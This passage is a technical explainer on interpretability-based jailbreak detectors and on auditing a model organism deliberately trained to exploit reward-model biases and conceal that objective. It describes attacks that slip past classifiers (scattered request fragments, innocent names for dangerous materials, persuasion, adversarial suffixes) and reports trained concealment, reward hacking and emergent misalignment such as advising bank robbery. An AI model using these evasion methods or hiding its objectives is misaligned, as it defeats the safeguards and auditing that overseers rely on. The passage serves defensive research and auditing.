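The two bomb prompts are the clearest evidence that the mechanisms vary, since the model and the method were the same. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused the direct request because of features for making a bomb, but it refused the prompt with spaced-out letters without those features. Refusal therefore has more than one trigger, and a detector that looked only for the "making a bomb" features would have missed the second prompt.

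## Building a detector for jailbreak prompts

Tracing explains one prompt at a time, but a detector has to work on prompts that nobody has traced. Builders usually fit a probe or a similar score to many labelled prompts. They have to choose what the score should track, where in the model to read it, how to combine readings from many tokens, and which prompts to use as examples.

### Choosing what to detect

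A "jailbreak detector" may be meant to detect a harmful request, the typical form of a jailbreak, a coming refusal or a successful attack. These often don't occur together. If a user tells a model to play a character without rules and then asks for a poem about the sea, the prompt has the form of a jailbreak but the request is harmless. A user who asks outright how to make a bomb has made a harmful request without a jailbreak, and the model will probably refuse. An attack succeeds only if the model gives an answer that would help someone do harm.

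| Target | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | A crime novelist's question about poisons | An attack that hides the harm from the model |
| Form of a jailbreak | Harmless role-play | An attack in ordinary, polite prose |
| Coming refusal | A harmless question that the model refuses by mistake | Any jailbreak that prevents the refusal |
| Successful attack | A detailed but harmless chemistry answer | A dangerous answer written in code |

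A company that wants to stop dangerous answers should care most about successful attacks. If it wants to find users who are testing its defences, it may prefer to detect any prompt that has the form of a jailbreak, since failed attempts matter too.

### The refusal direction

Refusals are convenient to study because they are easy to recognise in text. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) collected activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They computed a difference-of-means direction at every layer and at each chat-template token after the instruction. These tokens are fixed markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. From these candidates, they chose the direction that best controlled refusal on separate validation prompts while changing other behaviour as little as possible.

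They repeated this in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the chosen direction from the activations made the models much less likely to refuse harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, including a question about the health benefits of yoga.

That is strong causal evidence about refusal, but the direction makes a poor jailbreak detector. A jailbreak works by preventing a refusal, so a successful one should score low on it. For example, Arditi and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes, strings of odd-looking text that an optimisation program adds to a request, suppressed the spread of the refusal direction to later tokens.

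Later researchers have questioned whether there is only one refusal direction. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of safety across languages, summarises work by Wollschläger and colleagues in which families of directions could control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including some unrelated to safety, such as when the model lacks an ability or the request is unclear. The directions differed between categories, although those for safety and content policy were closer to each other than to the rest. Steering with them still produced a shared trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Someone who gathers examples by searching replies for "I can't" would mix these categories, and the resulting direction would partly reflect refusals unrelated to safety, such as those caused by broken links or missing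 attachments.

### Harmfulness as a separate signal

A model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) began by deleting the chat template tokens that follow a harmful instruction. Llama 3 8B's refusal rate fell from 96% to 58.9%, and two other models also refused less. This suggested that much of the refusal signal forms at those tokens, after the model has read the whole request.

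They therefore compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last template token. The informative cases were the models' mistakes, where harm and refusal come apart. For each mistake they computed

s = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₀)

where μ₁ is the mean activation on harmful instructions that the model refused and μ₀ the mean on harmless ones that it accepted. The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 for two arrows pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, so a positive s means that h is closer to the refused harmful group.

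At the last instruction token, harmful requests that the model had accepted mostly scored positive and harmless requests that it had refused mostly scored negative, so the activations there tracked whether a request was harmful. At the last template token the pattern reversed, so those activations tracked whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2 7B, the harmfulness and refusal directions from these two positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

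Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the two directions have different effects. After each instruction, they added a question about whether the prompt could cause harm and asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless instruction along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The comparison is not entirely even, because they applied the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the added question but the refusal direction to all tokens. The refusal direction had very little effect when they applied it only to the tokens before the question.

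Different jailbreaks lower different scores. Adversarial suffixes and role-play templates generally lowered the refusal score, but the harmfulness score sometimes stayed high. Persuasion attacks, which justify a request with reasons such as education or research, sometimes lowered the harmfulness score too. A harmfulness probe is therefore likely to miss persuasion attacks more often than the others.

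The researchers built such a detector, called Latent Guard, from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. It averages s over all layers at the last instruction token and flags the prompt if the result is positive. The table shows the percentage of prompts that Latent Guard classified correctly, followed by the percentage for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier with 8 billion parameters. The three attack columns include only successful jailbreaks.

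| Model protected | Adversarial suffix | Persuasion | Template | Harmless but refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100 / 100 | 41.6 / 0 | 100 / 76 | 100 / 84.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 91 / 99.2 | 65 / 6.8 | 100 / 50 | 78.5 / 50 |
| Qwen2 7B | 100 / 97.8 | 75 / 17.8 | 53.5 / 91.4 | 91.6 / 50 |

Both detectors had trouble catching jailbreaks that use persuasion, though Latent Guard had much less trouble. But the comparison does not hold their false-alarm rates equal, and Latent Guard's can be high. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages, the Qwen2 version of Latent Guard flagged about 20% of the safe messages, while Llama Guard 3 flagged about 7%.

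Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. It began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of those requests barely changed. A high harmfulness score with a low refusal score might therefore be a useful warning, although Latent Guard uses only the harmfulness score. The researchers studied models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and caution that larger ones may differ.

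### Layers and token positions

Most probes read a single layer, which builders have to choose. Arditi and colleagues chose theirs by intervening on the model. That makes sense for finding a direction that controls behaviour, but the chosen layer may not be the best one for detection. Builders who choose by detection performance instead need validation prompts separate from the test set.

Developers can also avoid choosing a layer by using all of them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic guards Claude against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers joined the activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long list and trained a linear probe on it. About 1.4% of a fixed set of attacks got past this probe, and every version that used fewer layers did worse.

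Reading all the layers takes little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. For L layers with d activations each, a linear probe needs about 2Ld arithmetic operations per token. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, Gemma 3 27B, this is about 377,000 operations. Even a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

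The token position a detector reads determines how early it can act. A probe at the end of the prompt can stop the conversation before the model writes anything, but some attacks show little sign of harm at that point. In the acronym jailbreak, the specific harm features became strong only during the reply. Cunningham and colleagues found a related problem in Anthropic's previous safeguards, which used one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. Some attackers scattered a harmful request across harmless-looking fragments, which the model reassembled as it answered. Others had the model use innocent names for dangerous materials, so the reply looked harmless to the classifier that checked only the reply.

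Their remedy was an "exchange classifier", which checks each part of the reply together with the prompt that led to it. The probe can do this at each new token, because the activations there contain information from the earlier text.

### Combining scores from many tokens

A probe that runs at every token produces a long series of scores, and the builders have to turn these into one decision. Taking the highest score makes the detector sensitive to a single odd token, while averaging over the whole exchange can hide a short dangerous passage in a long harmless one. Cunningham and colleagues averaged over a moving window of M tokens:

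z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M

where zₜ is the probe's raw score at token t before the sigmoid, and m in the last subscript is the window length M. The best window was around 16 tokens. Suppose one token scores 8 and the other 15 in the window score −2. The single token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the window average is −1.375, which gives about 20%. In use, they replaced the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, since it requires storing only one number.

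The labels create another difficulty, because they apply to whole exchanges. If a harmless introduction leads to dangerous instructions in one exchange and a safe explanation in another, the same opening tokens appear once with the label "harmful" and once with "harmless". Ordinary training would push the probe toward 50% on that introduction. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues gave each token a weight in the training loss:

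wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ᵢ/τ)

The sum runs over all scored tokens in the exchange, and τ, set to 1 here, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. If three tokens in a harmful exchange have smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 3, the third gets 99.8% of the weight, so scoring the first two as harmless adds almost nothing to the loss. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts most of the weight on the worst false alarm. That suits a system in which one alarm blocks the rest of the reply. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of missed attacks, and the probe did best with both.

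### Deciding what counts as an attack

A detector's training labels largely determine what it learns to detect. Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry". They acknowledged that this can't show whether other replies are coherent or harmful. For example, a nonsensical answer to a dangerous question would count as a non-refusal even though the attack had failed. They used a separate safety classifier to judge harm.

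Detecting a successful jailbreak requires a stricter test. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's account of its earlier system, includes a guide for grading whether an answer covers enough of the topics in a rubric, shows technical understanding and offers concrete steps. In the newer work, an answer counts as harmful if it meets at least half as many rubric criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. That cut-off is a judgement, and an answer below it could still help someone do harm.

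The harmful examples also need to cover the kinds of harm that will appear in use. Zhao and colleagues found that in Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. A detector built from questions about violence may therefore miss questions about fraud, even if the model would refuse both in much the same way.

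Harmless examples need as much care. If they are all recipes and homework questions, a probe can separate them from the harmful examples by topic. It helps to include questions such as "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", which Llama 3 8B refused even though "strangle" here refers to a financial strategy. Zhao and colleagues took the wrongly refused prompts in their test from a collection of such questions, and Latent Guard classified most of them correctly. But they also used other prompts from that collection when gathering harmless examples, so the style was not entirely new to the detector.

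Ordinary conversations are a poor test of how often a detector flags harmless scientific requests. Cunningham and colleagues set their probe and their external classifiers to refuse 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a collection of everyday conversations with ChatGPT. At that setting, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

### An entropy signal that fails on similar prompts

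A detector can score very well on one set of harmless prompts and fail completely on another. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, looked for a signal that needs no trained classifier. They took the activations at an intermediate layer and applied the model's final output step early, a technique called the logit lens. This gives a rough set of next-token probabilities for each position in the prompt. They then calculated the entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over possible tokens:

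H = −Σ p log p

Low entropy (H) means that a few tokens have most of the probability. The researchers studied how H changes over the prompt. On two of the three models, their most successful measure was monotonicity, the share of steps between neighbouring tokens at which H moves in a chosen direction. If the values of H are 5.0, 4.2, 4.5, 3.9 and 3.1, three of the four steps go down, so the downward monotonicity is 0.75.

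At layer 22 of Llama-3.1-8B, this measure had a mean AUROC of 0.941 across six pairings of harmful and harmless datasets. Qwen3-8B reached the same average at layer 25. In Gemma-7b, however, harmful prompts had more upward steps than harmless ones, and the AUROC was 0.759 after the researchers reversed the direction. With the Llama direction, it would have been about 0.24, well below chance. The researchers estimated the direction separately for each model and warn that further training might change it. Someone who reuses a detector on a new model without checking the direction could therefore rank harmless prompts as more dangerous than harmful ones.

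The data are also only loosely about jailbreaks. The harmful prompts came from benchmarks of harmful requests, and the researchers did not check whether any of them produced a harmful answer. The Llama and Gemma versions were base models, which have not been trained to refuse. The result is about separating collections of prompts and gives little information about whether an attack has overcome a model's defences.

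For a harder test, Nikolenko and colleagues replaced the harmless prompts with the benign set from JailbreakBench, whose topics and wording are closer to those of harmful requests. One of these prompts asks how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. The mean AUROC fell to 0.348 on Llama and 0.347 on Qwen.

The researchers attribute the drop to overlap between the two groups, and say the signal captures the structure of a prompt rather than the harm in it. But overlap alone would only bring the AUROC down to about 0.5. On Llama, one of the three pairings scored 0.090, so the signal separated the groups quite well but in the wrong order. It probably reflected some other difference between the datasets.

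Prompt length is a plausible candidate. The researchers list it among the things that affect entropy, but leave a comparison with a length-based detector to future work. Their layer-by-layer results add to the suspicion because, on Llama, the highest entropy value in the prompt had an AUROC of 0.930 at the first layer they read, before the model had done much processing. Monotonicity already had an AUROC of 0.931 by layer 4 of 32, so the claim that the signal is concentrated in the middle of the network does not hold well for this measure. A builder who sees a result like this should compare it with a detector that counts only words.

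### Measuring an intervention

Some researchers act on a detector's output and report how many attacks this stopped. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) trained a small classifier for each layer and used the classifiers to decide which layers the model should skip.

They first arranged one layer's activations in a three-way table, with one entry x for each prompt n, token position t and activation j. They then approximated the table with 20 repeated patterns:

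x(n, t, j) ≈ Σ aᵣ(n) bᵣ(t) cᵣ(j)

Here r runs from 1 to 20, and aᵣ(n) is the strength of pattern r in prompt n. These 20 strengths were the classifier's only input. Across eight models, the classifiers separated jailbreak prompts from harmless ones well, often from early layers. Kadali and Papalexakis caution that success at a layer does not mean that the layer causes the jailbreak.

The intervention used a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusal behaviour already disabled, so that the model's own refusals would not affect the result. When a layer's classifier gave a jailbreak probability above 0.7, the model skipped that layer's output. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreak prompts, while 94 of 100 harmless prompts still received a suitable answer. Skipping only the attention parts reduced these counts to 61 and 92.

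These figures measure mitigation, so they can't be read as a catch rate of 78% and a false-alarm rate of 6%. A jailbreak that the classifiers flagged would still count as a miss if it succeeded after the model skipped a layer, and a harmless prompt they flagged would count as a success if the answer wasn't damaged. To measure detection, the study would have to record which prompts triggered the classifiers, regardless of what the model wrote afterwards.

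The figure of 78 is hard to interpret, even as a measure of mitigation. The study counted truncated, repetitive or incoherent replies to jailbreak prompts as successful defences. It gives no figures for the same prompts without the intervention, so some of the 78 jailbreaks might have failed anyway. The test jailbreaks came from the same collection as the training jailbreaks and included no optimised attacks such as adversarial suffixes. The result shows that skipping layers can disrupt many instruction-style jailbreaks on this model, but that it also degrades some harmless conversations.

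### When attacks are rare

Half of the prompts in that test were attacks. Attacks are rare on a public service, so false alarms can outnumber correct ones, as in the earlier example of a million conversations. The next example, also with assumed numbers, extends that calculation to two detectors. A service receives 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are attacks. One detector catches 90% of the attacks and has a 1% false-alarm rate.

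| | Attacks | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |
| Flagged | 90 | 999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 |

The detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 90 / (90 + 999), or about 8%. If the service refused every flagged prompt, it would refuse about 11 harmless prompts for each attack it stopped. If its results carried over to the same traffic, the layer-skipping intervention would do worse, stopping 78 attacks and spoiling the answers to nearly 6,000 harmless prompts.

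A second check can greatly improve precision. Suppose the service sends only the 1,089 flagged prompts to another detector, which also catches 90% of attacks and has a 1% false-alarm rate. If the two detectors make their errors independently, the second one confirms 81 of the 90 attacks and about 10 of the 999 false alarms. Precision rises to 89%, but the service now misses 19 attacks instead of 10.

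Independence here means that a harmless prompt wrongly flagged by the first detector is no more likely than any other harmless prompt to be flagged by the second. This is a strong assumption, because the first detector's false alarms will include many questions about poisons, explosives and hacking, which are also the harmless prompts another detector is most likely to flag. If the second detector flagged 30% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 300 would remain and precision would be only 21%. Dependence can also help, since an attack that is easy for one detector to catch is often easy for the other, and the second check would then miss fewer than nine of the attacks the first one caught. The service can estimate both effects by running the second detector on prompts that the first has flagged, but not by multiplying error rates from separate tests.

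The first detector can flag prompts on weaker evidence because it doesn't refuse anything by itself. Lowering its threshold sends more harmless prompts to the second check, which uses more computing time, but the first detector also misses fewer attacks.

### Probes in Anthropic's safeguards

Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 follows this two-stage plan. The probe reads Claude's activations throughout each exchange. When its score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, a fine-tuned version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines both:

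z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

A very high probe score from the first stage can therefore still lead to a refusal when the second-stage classifier is unsure.

Cunningham and colleagues chose this combination because the probe's and the classifier's scores on attack attempts had a lower rank correlation than those of two external classifiers. This may be because the probe uses the internal activations of the model it protects, while an external classifier processes the text again with a different model. They measured the correlation on attacks, so it doesn't establish that the two make independent errors on harmless prompts, which matters most for precision. Their offline test also slightly favored the combination because they chose the best mixing weight on the test set, but equal weights did almost as well.

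They compared four systems. The costs in the table are relative to the earlier safeguards, not to the cost of running Claude. An attack is "high-risk" if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons-related questions.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk attacks found per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
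| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two external classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in computing power. The whole system needed roughly a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier, and the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, in which the system scored real traffic without blocking it. At that rate, it would refuse about 50 of every 100,000 requests, including any real attacks. That is far fewer than the 999 false alarms in the assumed example, although the refusal rate alone doesn't show how many of the 50 would be mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compare this rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original system in 2025. But their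 own later version of that design refused only 0.073%, and two of the systems in the table refused less than the final one.

To measure robustness, Anthropic offered outsiders up to $35,000 for attacks that worked across the eight questions. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. One attack was high-risk, but none got the model to answer all eight questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. This is an impressive result, since attackers with money at stake are a much harder test than a fixed list of old jailbreaks.

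The ranking of the systems is less certain, because a single success is very little data for estimating a rate. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, but if attempts were independent, they would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The difference from the system without a probe could easily be due to chance. Anthropic also changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions partway through the series of tests, and the systems protected different Claude models.

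The bounty programme also does not represent every attacker. Expert testers outside it used substantial effort and automated tools to find attacks that got answers to all the questions from the version with two external classifiers. During development, Cunningham and colleagues also found that ordinary software bugs could let attacks through regardless of how good the classifiers were. They recommend testing the complete system in the form users will encounter and regularly repeating the human attacks.

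## Searching for an objective learned from a flawed reward signal

A flawed reward may teach a model an odd habit that appears only in recipes, or a general aim of pleasing whatever scores its answers. Someone looking for such an aim has no conversations labelled "aim present" and "aim absent", whereas the builders of a jailbreak detector have labelled examples. To test whether interpretability tools can find such an aim, researchers at Anthropic first trained a model to have one.

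### A model built to please a biased reward model

A model organism is a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw, in this case a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Lindsey and colleagues, Marks and colleagues first invented a study in which Oxford University researchers discovered that the reward models used to train AI systems have a set of strange preferences. They then trained Claude on made-up documents about the study, using ordinary next-word prediction. None of the documents was a conversation, so at this stage the model learned about the preferences without being trained to act on them.

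The documents described 52 biases that reward models supposedly had, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, to political answers that encouraged voting, and to poems followed by a rhyme about the poem. Most of the biases are silly, but a model that acted on all of them could do real harm. For example, reward models supposedly gave lower scores to health answers that recommended seeing a doctor.

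Marks and colleagues then used example answers and reinforcement learning to train the model to act on most of the biases. They held out five, which the model had read about but was never rewarded for satisfying. They also penalised any mention of the biases, and the model learned not to disclose them when asked.

During training, the model acted more often on the held-out biases as well as the trained ones. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that it had learned a general strategy of pleasing reward models rather than a list of memorised habits. In a further test that supports this conclusion, they described a new preference in the prompt and attributed it either to a reward model or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. How much more the model responded to preferences attributed to reward models grew by 11 percentage points during training.

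That last figure comes from *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). They rebuilt the model organism in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, whose weights are public. They used the same documents but replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer in a pair over the other. They scored each answer by counting the biases that suited the context and appeared in the answer. For example, a soup recipe with chocolate and a needless decimal place would score 2. For each prompt, they paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest-scoring.

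The researchers trained on 46 biases and held out five. The remaining one seems to be a supposed bias against answers admitting that flawed training might affect a model's behaviour, and it was the reason for the final stage. In that stage, Claude tried many ways to make the Llama model confess, and training favoured the replies that concealed the objective.

The Llama model also acted on the held-out biases more often after preference training. But when the prompt described a new bias, attributing it to a reward model made only a small difference, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. The evidence for a general aim is therefore weaker for Llama than for Claude.

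Sheshadri and colleagues also tried training the Llama model to imitate only the high-scoring answers. This made the trained biases more common but the held-out ones rarer. They suspect their filter let through examples where a held-out bias would have fitted but didn't appear, which taught the model to leave it out. The model generalised quite differently under the two training methods, even though the documents and scoring rule were the same. An investigator therefore can't tell from a reward's flaw alone whether the model learned an aim or a set of habits.

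### Reading the start of the assistant's turn

A feature tied to the assistant's character should be active in nearly all conversations at the chat-template tokens that open the assistant's turn, while features for topics like cooking or law are active there only in some. These tokens are therefore a sensible place to look when the investigator doesn't know which topics matter.

The search starts by ranking the features. Sheshadri and colleagues used a publicly available sparse autoencoder and computed

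S(i) = Σ zᵢ(n)

where zᵢ(n) is the activation of feature i on the assistant token in prompt n, and the sum runs over all the prompts in their preference-training data. They then examined the 20 features with the highest totals.

This ranking is crude because features for ordinary assistant behaviour will also score highly. An investigator who has a copy of the model from before the suspect training can instead rank features by how much their average activation has changed. Suppose feature A averages 9 in both copies, while feature B rises from 0.1 to 4. The simple total puts A first, but B is the one to investigate. Features can also drift during harmless training, so a large change is only a reason to look more closely.

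In the next check, Lindsey and colleagues gave the Claude model organism 100 short questions and statements, each once formatted as a conversation and once as plain text. One feature was active in all 100 conversations but in only one of the plain-text versions, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. That exception makes sense because one of the biases concerns poems. Five related features were active in 19% to 100% of the conversations and in no more than 3% of the plain-text versions.

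A feature that only represents the chat format would pass the same check, so the investigator also has to look at which documents activate the feature. In ordinary text, the main feature was active almost exclusively in passages about the fictional study or the reward model biases it described. The chat result was alarming because this same feature was active whenever the model was about to answer as an assistant.

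The five related features were harder to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues identified them partly from the words the features promoted, such as words about voting or calling 911, and from mentions of the biases in some of the passages that activated them. The researchers also looked for strong input from the main feature in the features' attribution graphs. This criterion is slightly circular, since features chosen for their connection to the main feature will appear connected to it.

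The 100-to-1 result also doesn't show when the connection formed. Lindsey and colleagues think it most likely arose when the model was trained to act on the biases. But the counts come from the finished model, and the documents about AI training might already have linked the biases to assistants. Running the same 200 prompts through a copy saved after the document stage would help settle this.

The search had advantages that a real investigation might lack. Lindsey and colleagues knew about the planted objective, and they trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features specifically for this model. The transcoder's training data included the fictional documents, though no conversations, so it could learn a feature for the concept they needed. In ordinary training, no document lists the flaws in the reward, and a model could learn to exploit a flaw without a separate concept of it.

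### Inhibiting the bias features

The last step of the search is to intervene on the features and test whether they affect the answers. Before doing this, Lindsey and colleagues built attribution graphs for several biased replies, which suggested that the bias features worked together with features for the topic. In a reply about law schools, for example, bias and law features together promoted phrases such as "remember" and "by the way", which led into irrelevant civic advice. This explains how bias features that are always active could produce a rhyme in one conversation and advice to call 911 in another.

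They then inhibited the bias features in the model itself:

| Biased addition | Rewarded in training? | Before | After inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhyme about the poem | No | About 48% | About 12% |
| Advice to call 911 | No | 42% | 6% |
| Encouragement to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |

The first row comes from one conversation about a poem, and the other two come from the conversation about law schools. In the poem conversation, the model became much more likely to end its reply after the poem. In the law school conversation, the researchers sampled 50 continuations, so 6% is three replies.

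The results for the two held-out biases are the most informative. Training had never rewarded those additions, but the model made them far less often when the researchers inhibited features for the biases in general. This is good evidence that a shared mechanism contributed to both behaviours.

However, the researchers set the features to −10 times their usual activation, which is a stronger intervention than switching them off. This can push an answer away from the biased behaviour even if the features originally contributed only a little to it. A useful control would be to apply equally strong inhibition to other features that are active in every conversation, and see whether the additions also disappear. Lindsey and colleagues report no such control for these examples.

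### When a learned habit does most of the work

In the chocolate example, the model organism answered "Chocolate" with a probability of 49% when asked for the best soup ingredient in one word. In this case, however, the bias features promoted the answer only weakly in the attribution graph, and paths that didn't depend on them promoted it more strongly. Features for herbs and aromatics, which are active in recipes that have nothing to do with chocolate, directly raised the probability of "Chocolate".

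Mentioning chocolate was one of the trained biases, unlike the rhyme and the emergency advice. Lindsey and colleagues infer that training gave the model a direct habit of mentioning chocolate when the topic was food, in addition to the general mechanism for getting high scores from reward models.

Inhibiting the bias features still changed the answer to "Vegetables", which can be consistent with the graph, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose the habit adds 3 points to the score for "Chocolate", the bias features add 0.5, and "Vegetables" has a score of 2. Switching the bias features off leaves "Chocolate" ahead, 3 to 2. If the experimenter instead sets them to −3 times their usual activation, they subtract 1.5, and "Vegetables" wins, 2 to 1.5. The intervention shows that the features can change the answer, but not that the answer depended mainly on them.

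Finding a learned objective therefore doesn't explain every behaviour the flawed reward produced. Removing the objective could leave strong habits behind, and a monitor that tracked only the bias features could miss harmful answers caused by a habit. Conversely, an investigator who traced only the soup answer might decide that the model had learned a quirk about food and miss the general mechanism. So it's worth tracing several behaviours, including some that the reward never directly encouraged.

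### What survived concealment training

In the Llama replication, directly asking the model about its odd habits revealed their source until the researchers trained it not to disclose this in a final stage. Before that stage, the model would attribute the habits to biased reward models and cite the fictional Oxford study. Afterwards, when a user asked why it gave a probability both as a percentage and as odds, it replied that it found the format helpful.

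Sheshadri and colleagues ran 100 automated conversations with the model from each stage of training. After concealment training, the confession rate was close to zero, even when the questioner knew the biases or wrote the opening words of the model's reply. It also failed to confess under two less direct methods, which had it write the user's next message or continue a text about "the assistant". In the original Claude model organism, these methods had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively.

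The feature ranking still produced a lead in feature 30277, one of the top 20. This feature was active where the model inserted a country's population, used unnecessary decimals, recommended a film or encouraged voting, and also on the training documents about the Oxford study and on descriptions of the biases. This suggests that the model had connected several different behaviours with its training text about reward models, and that concealment training had not removed the connection.

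In the original Llama model, feature 30277 was active mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry, and on text about machine learning. An alarm based on this feature would probably go off in many harmless chemistry lessons. The sparse autoencoder was also trained on the original model, not on the model organism, so its features may not separate the organism's concepts cleanly.

Population figures and decimals look a little like technical writing, but film recommendations and appeals to vote don't. To find out how much of the feature's activity comes from the wording, an investigator could run both models on the same biased replies. If the feature were equally active in both, it would be responding to the text rather than to anything learned from the reward. Sheshadri and colleagues report neither this comparison nor an experiment that inhibits the feature, so the causal evidence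 from Claude doesn't carry over to feature 30277.

They also don't know whether it would help an auditor who wasn't told about the objective. Marks and colleagues gave their model to four human teams to investigate, but the replication didn't repeat this test. An auditor would have seen 20 features, one of which usually responds to chemistry. The mismatch could be a clue, since there is no obvious reason for a chemistry feature to be active before an answer about law schools, but the auditor would still have to notice it and decide to pursue it.

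### Features that separate concealment from confession

An independent researcher used the released Llama model to look for signs of the concealment itself. The public training data contain 3,573 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, but the model hides the objective in one and admits to it in the other. The researcher averaged the activations at layer 50 over each reply, converted the averages into sparse-autoencoder features, and tested all 65,536 features for differences between the two kinds of reply.

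With so many tests, hundreds or thousands of features could pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The researcher used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving about 0.00000076. The researcher reported that 43 features passed and were consistently more active during concealment. That count needs checking, because one of the five features listed as passing has a p-value of 0.0000045, above the corrected threshold. The researcher also describes the method as a test of paired replies, but the published code treats the two groups as unrelated.

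A bigger problem is that the features may respond to wording rather than concealment. One was most active on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another on replies that open by praising the question. Sheshadri and colleagues created the concealing replies by explicitly instructing the model to lie and avoid the subject, so the two groups of replies were bound to differ in wording. The original Llama model, which had no hidden objective, showed some of the same differences in feature activity when it processed the replies. For one feature the difference was about half as large as in the model organism, and for another it was larger. A third showed almost no difference in the original model, which makes it a better candidate for something the concealment training created.

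The signal disappeared when the researcher averaged over the whole conversation. Such averaging, or pooling, can hide a local difference, as it can in a jailbreak probe. Suppose a feature averages 0.5 in a concealing reply and 0.3 in a confession, and the reply makes up 50 of the conversation's 500 tokens. The other 450 tokens are the same in both versions, so averaging over the whole conversation shrinks the difference from 0.2 to about 0.02. A test that ignores the pairing can then miss the difference, because the averages vary much more from one conversation to another.

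Truncation may be an even simpler explanation. The published code cuts off texts after 512 tokens, and if the researcher applied the same limit to whole conversations, many of the final replies could have been missing altogether. The result is a good reason to measure the reply separately, but it doesn't show that the rest of the conversation contains no sign of concealment.

### A feature for a misaligned persona

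A flawed reward can also have broader effects than a set of strange preferences. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) examines emergent misalignment, in which training on bad answers in one narrow area leads to harmful behaviour in others. For example, after learning to give incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

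OpenAI researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the base model underlying GPT-4o, then looked for features that became more active after the model was trained on incorrect answers. One feature's activity increased notably more after this training than after training on correct answers. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, including a war criminal and a fictional villain. The researchers called it the "misaligned persona" feature.

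Steering the original model toward the feature made it give misaligned answers, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it reduced their misalignment. Steering away almost completely suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, but worked less well after training on bad legal advice. Steering the original model strongly enough to cause misalignment also made some of its answers incoherent, so it only roughly imitated the effect of fine-tuning.

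These GPT-4o models learned from examples of bad answers, not from a reward. In a separate experiment, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded incorrect information or vulnerable code. This also caused broader misalignment, especially in a version that hadn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. The evidence about the model's persona came from its chain of thought, where it occasionally described itself as having a "bad boy persona". The steering results don't establish that the GPT-4o feature caused the misalignment in o3-mini.

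Later work suggests that the GPT-4o finding extends to other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) compared four open models before and after training on misaligned data. Features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became stronger, while features related to safety and the assistant's identity became weaker. Steering individual features caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and could return misaligned models almost to the rates of misaligned answers they had before the training. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text linked to the causal features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

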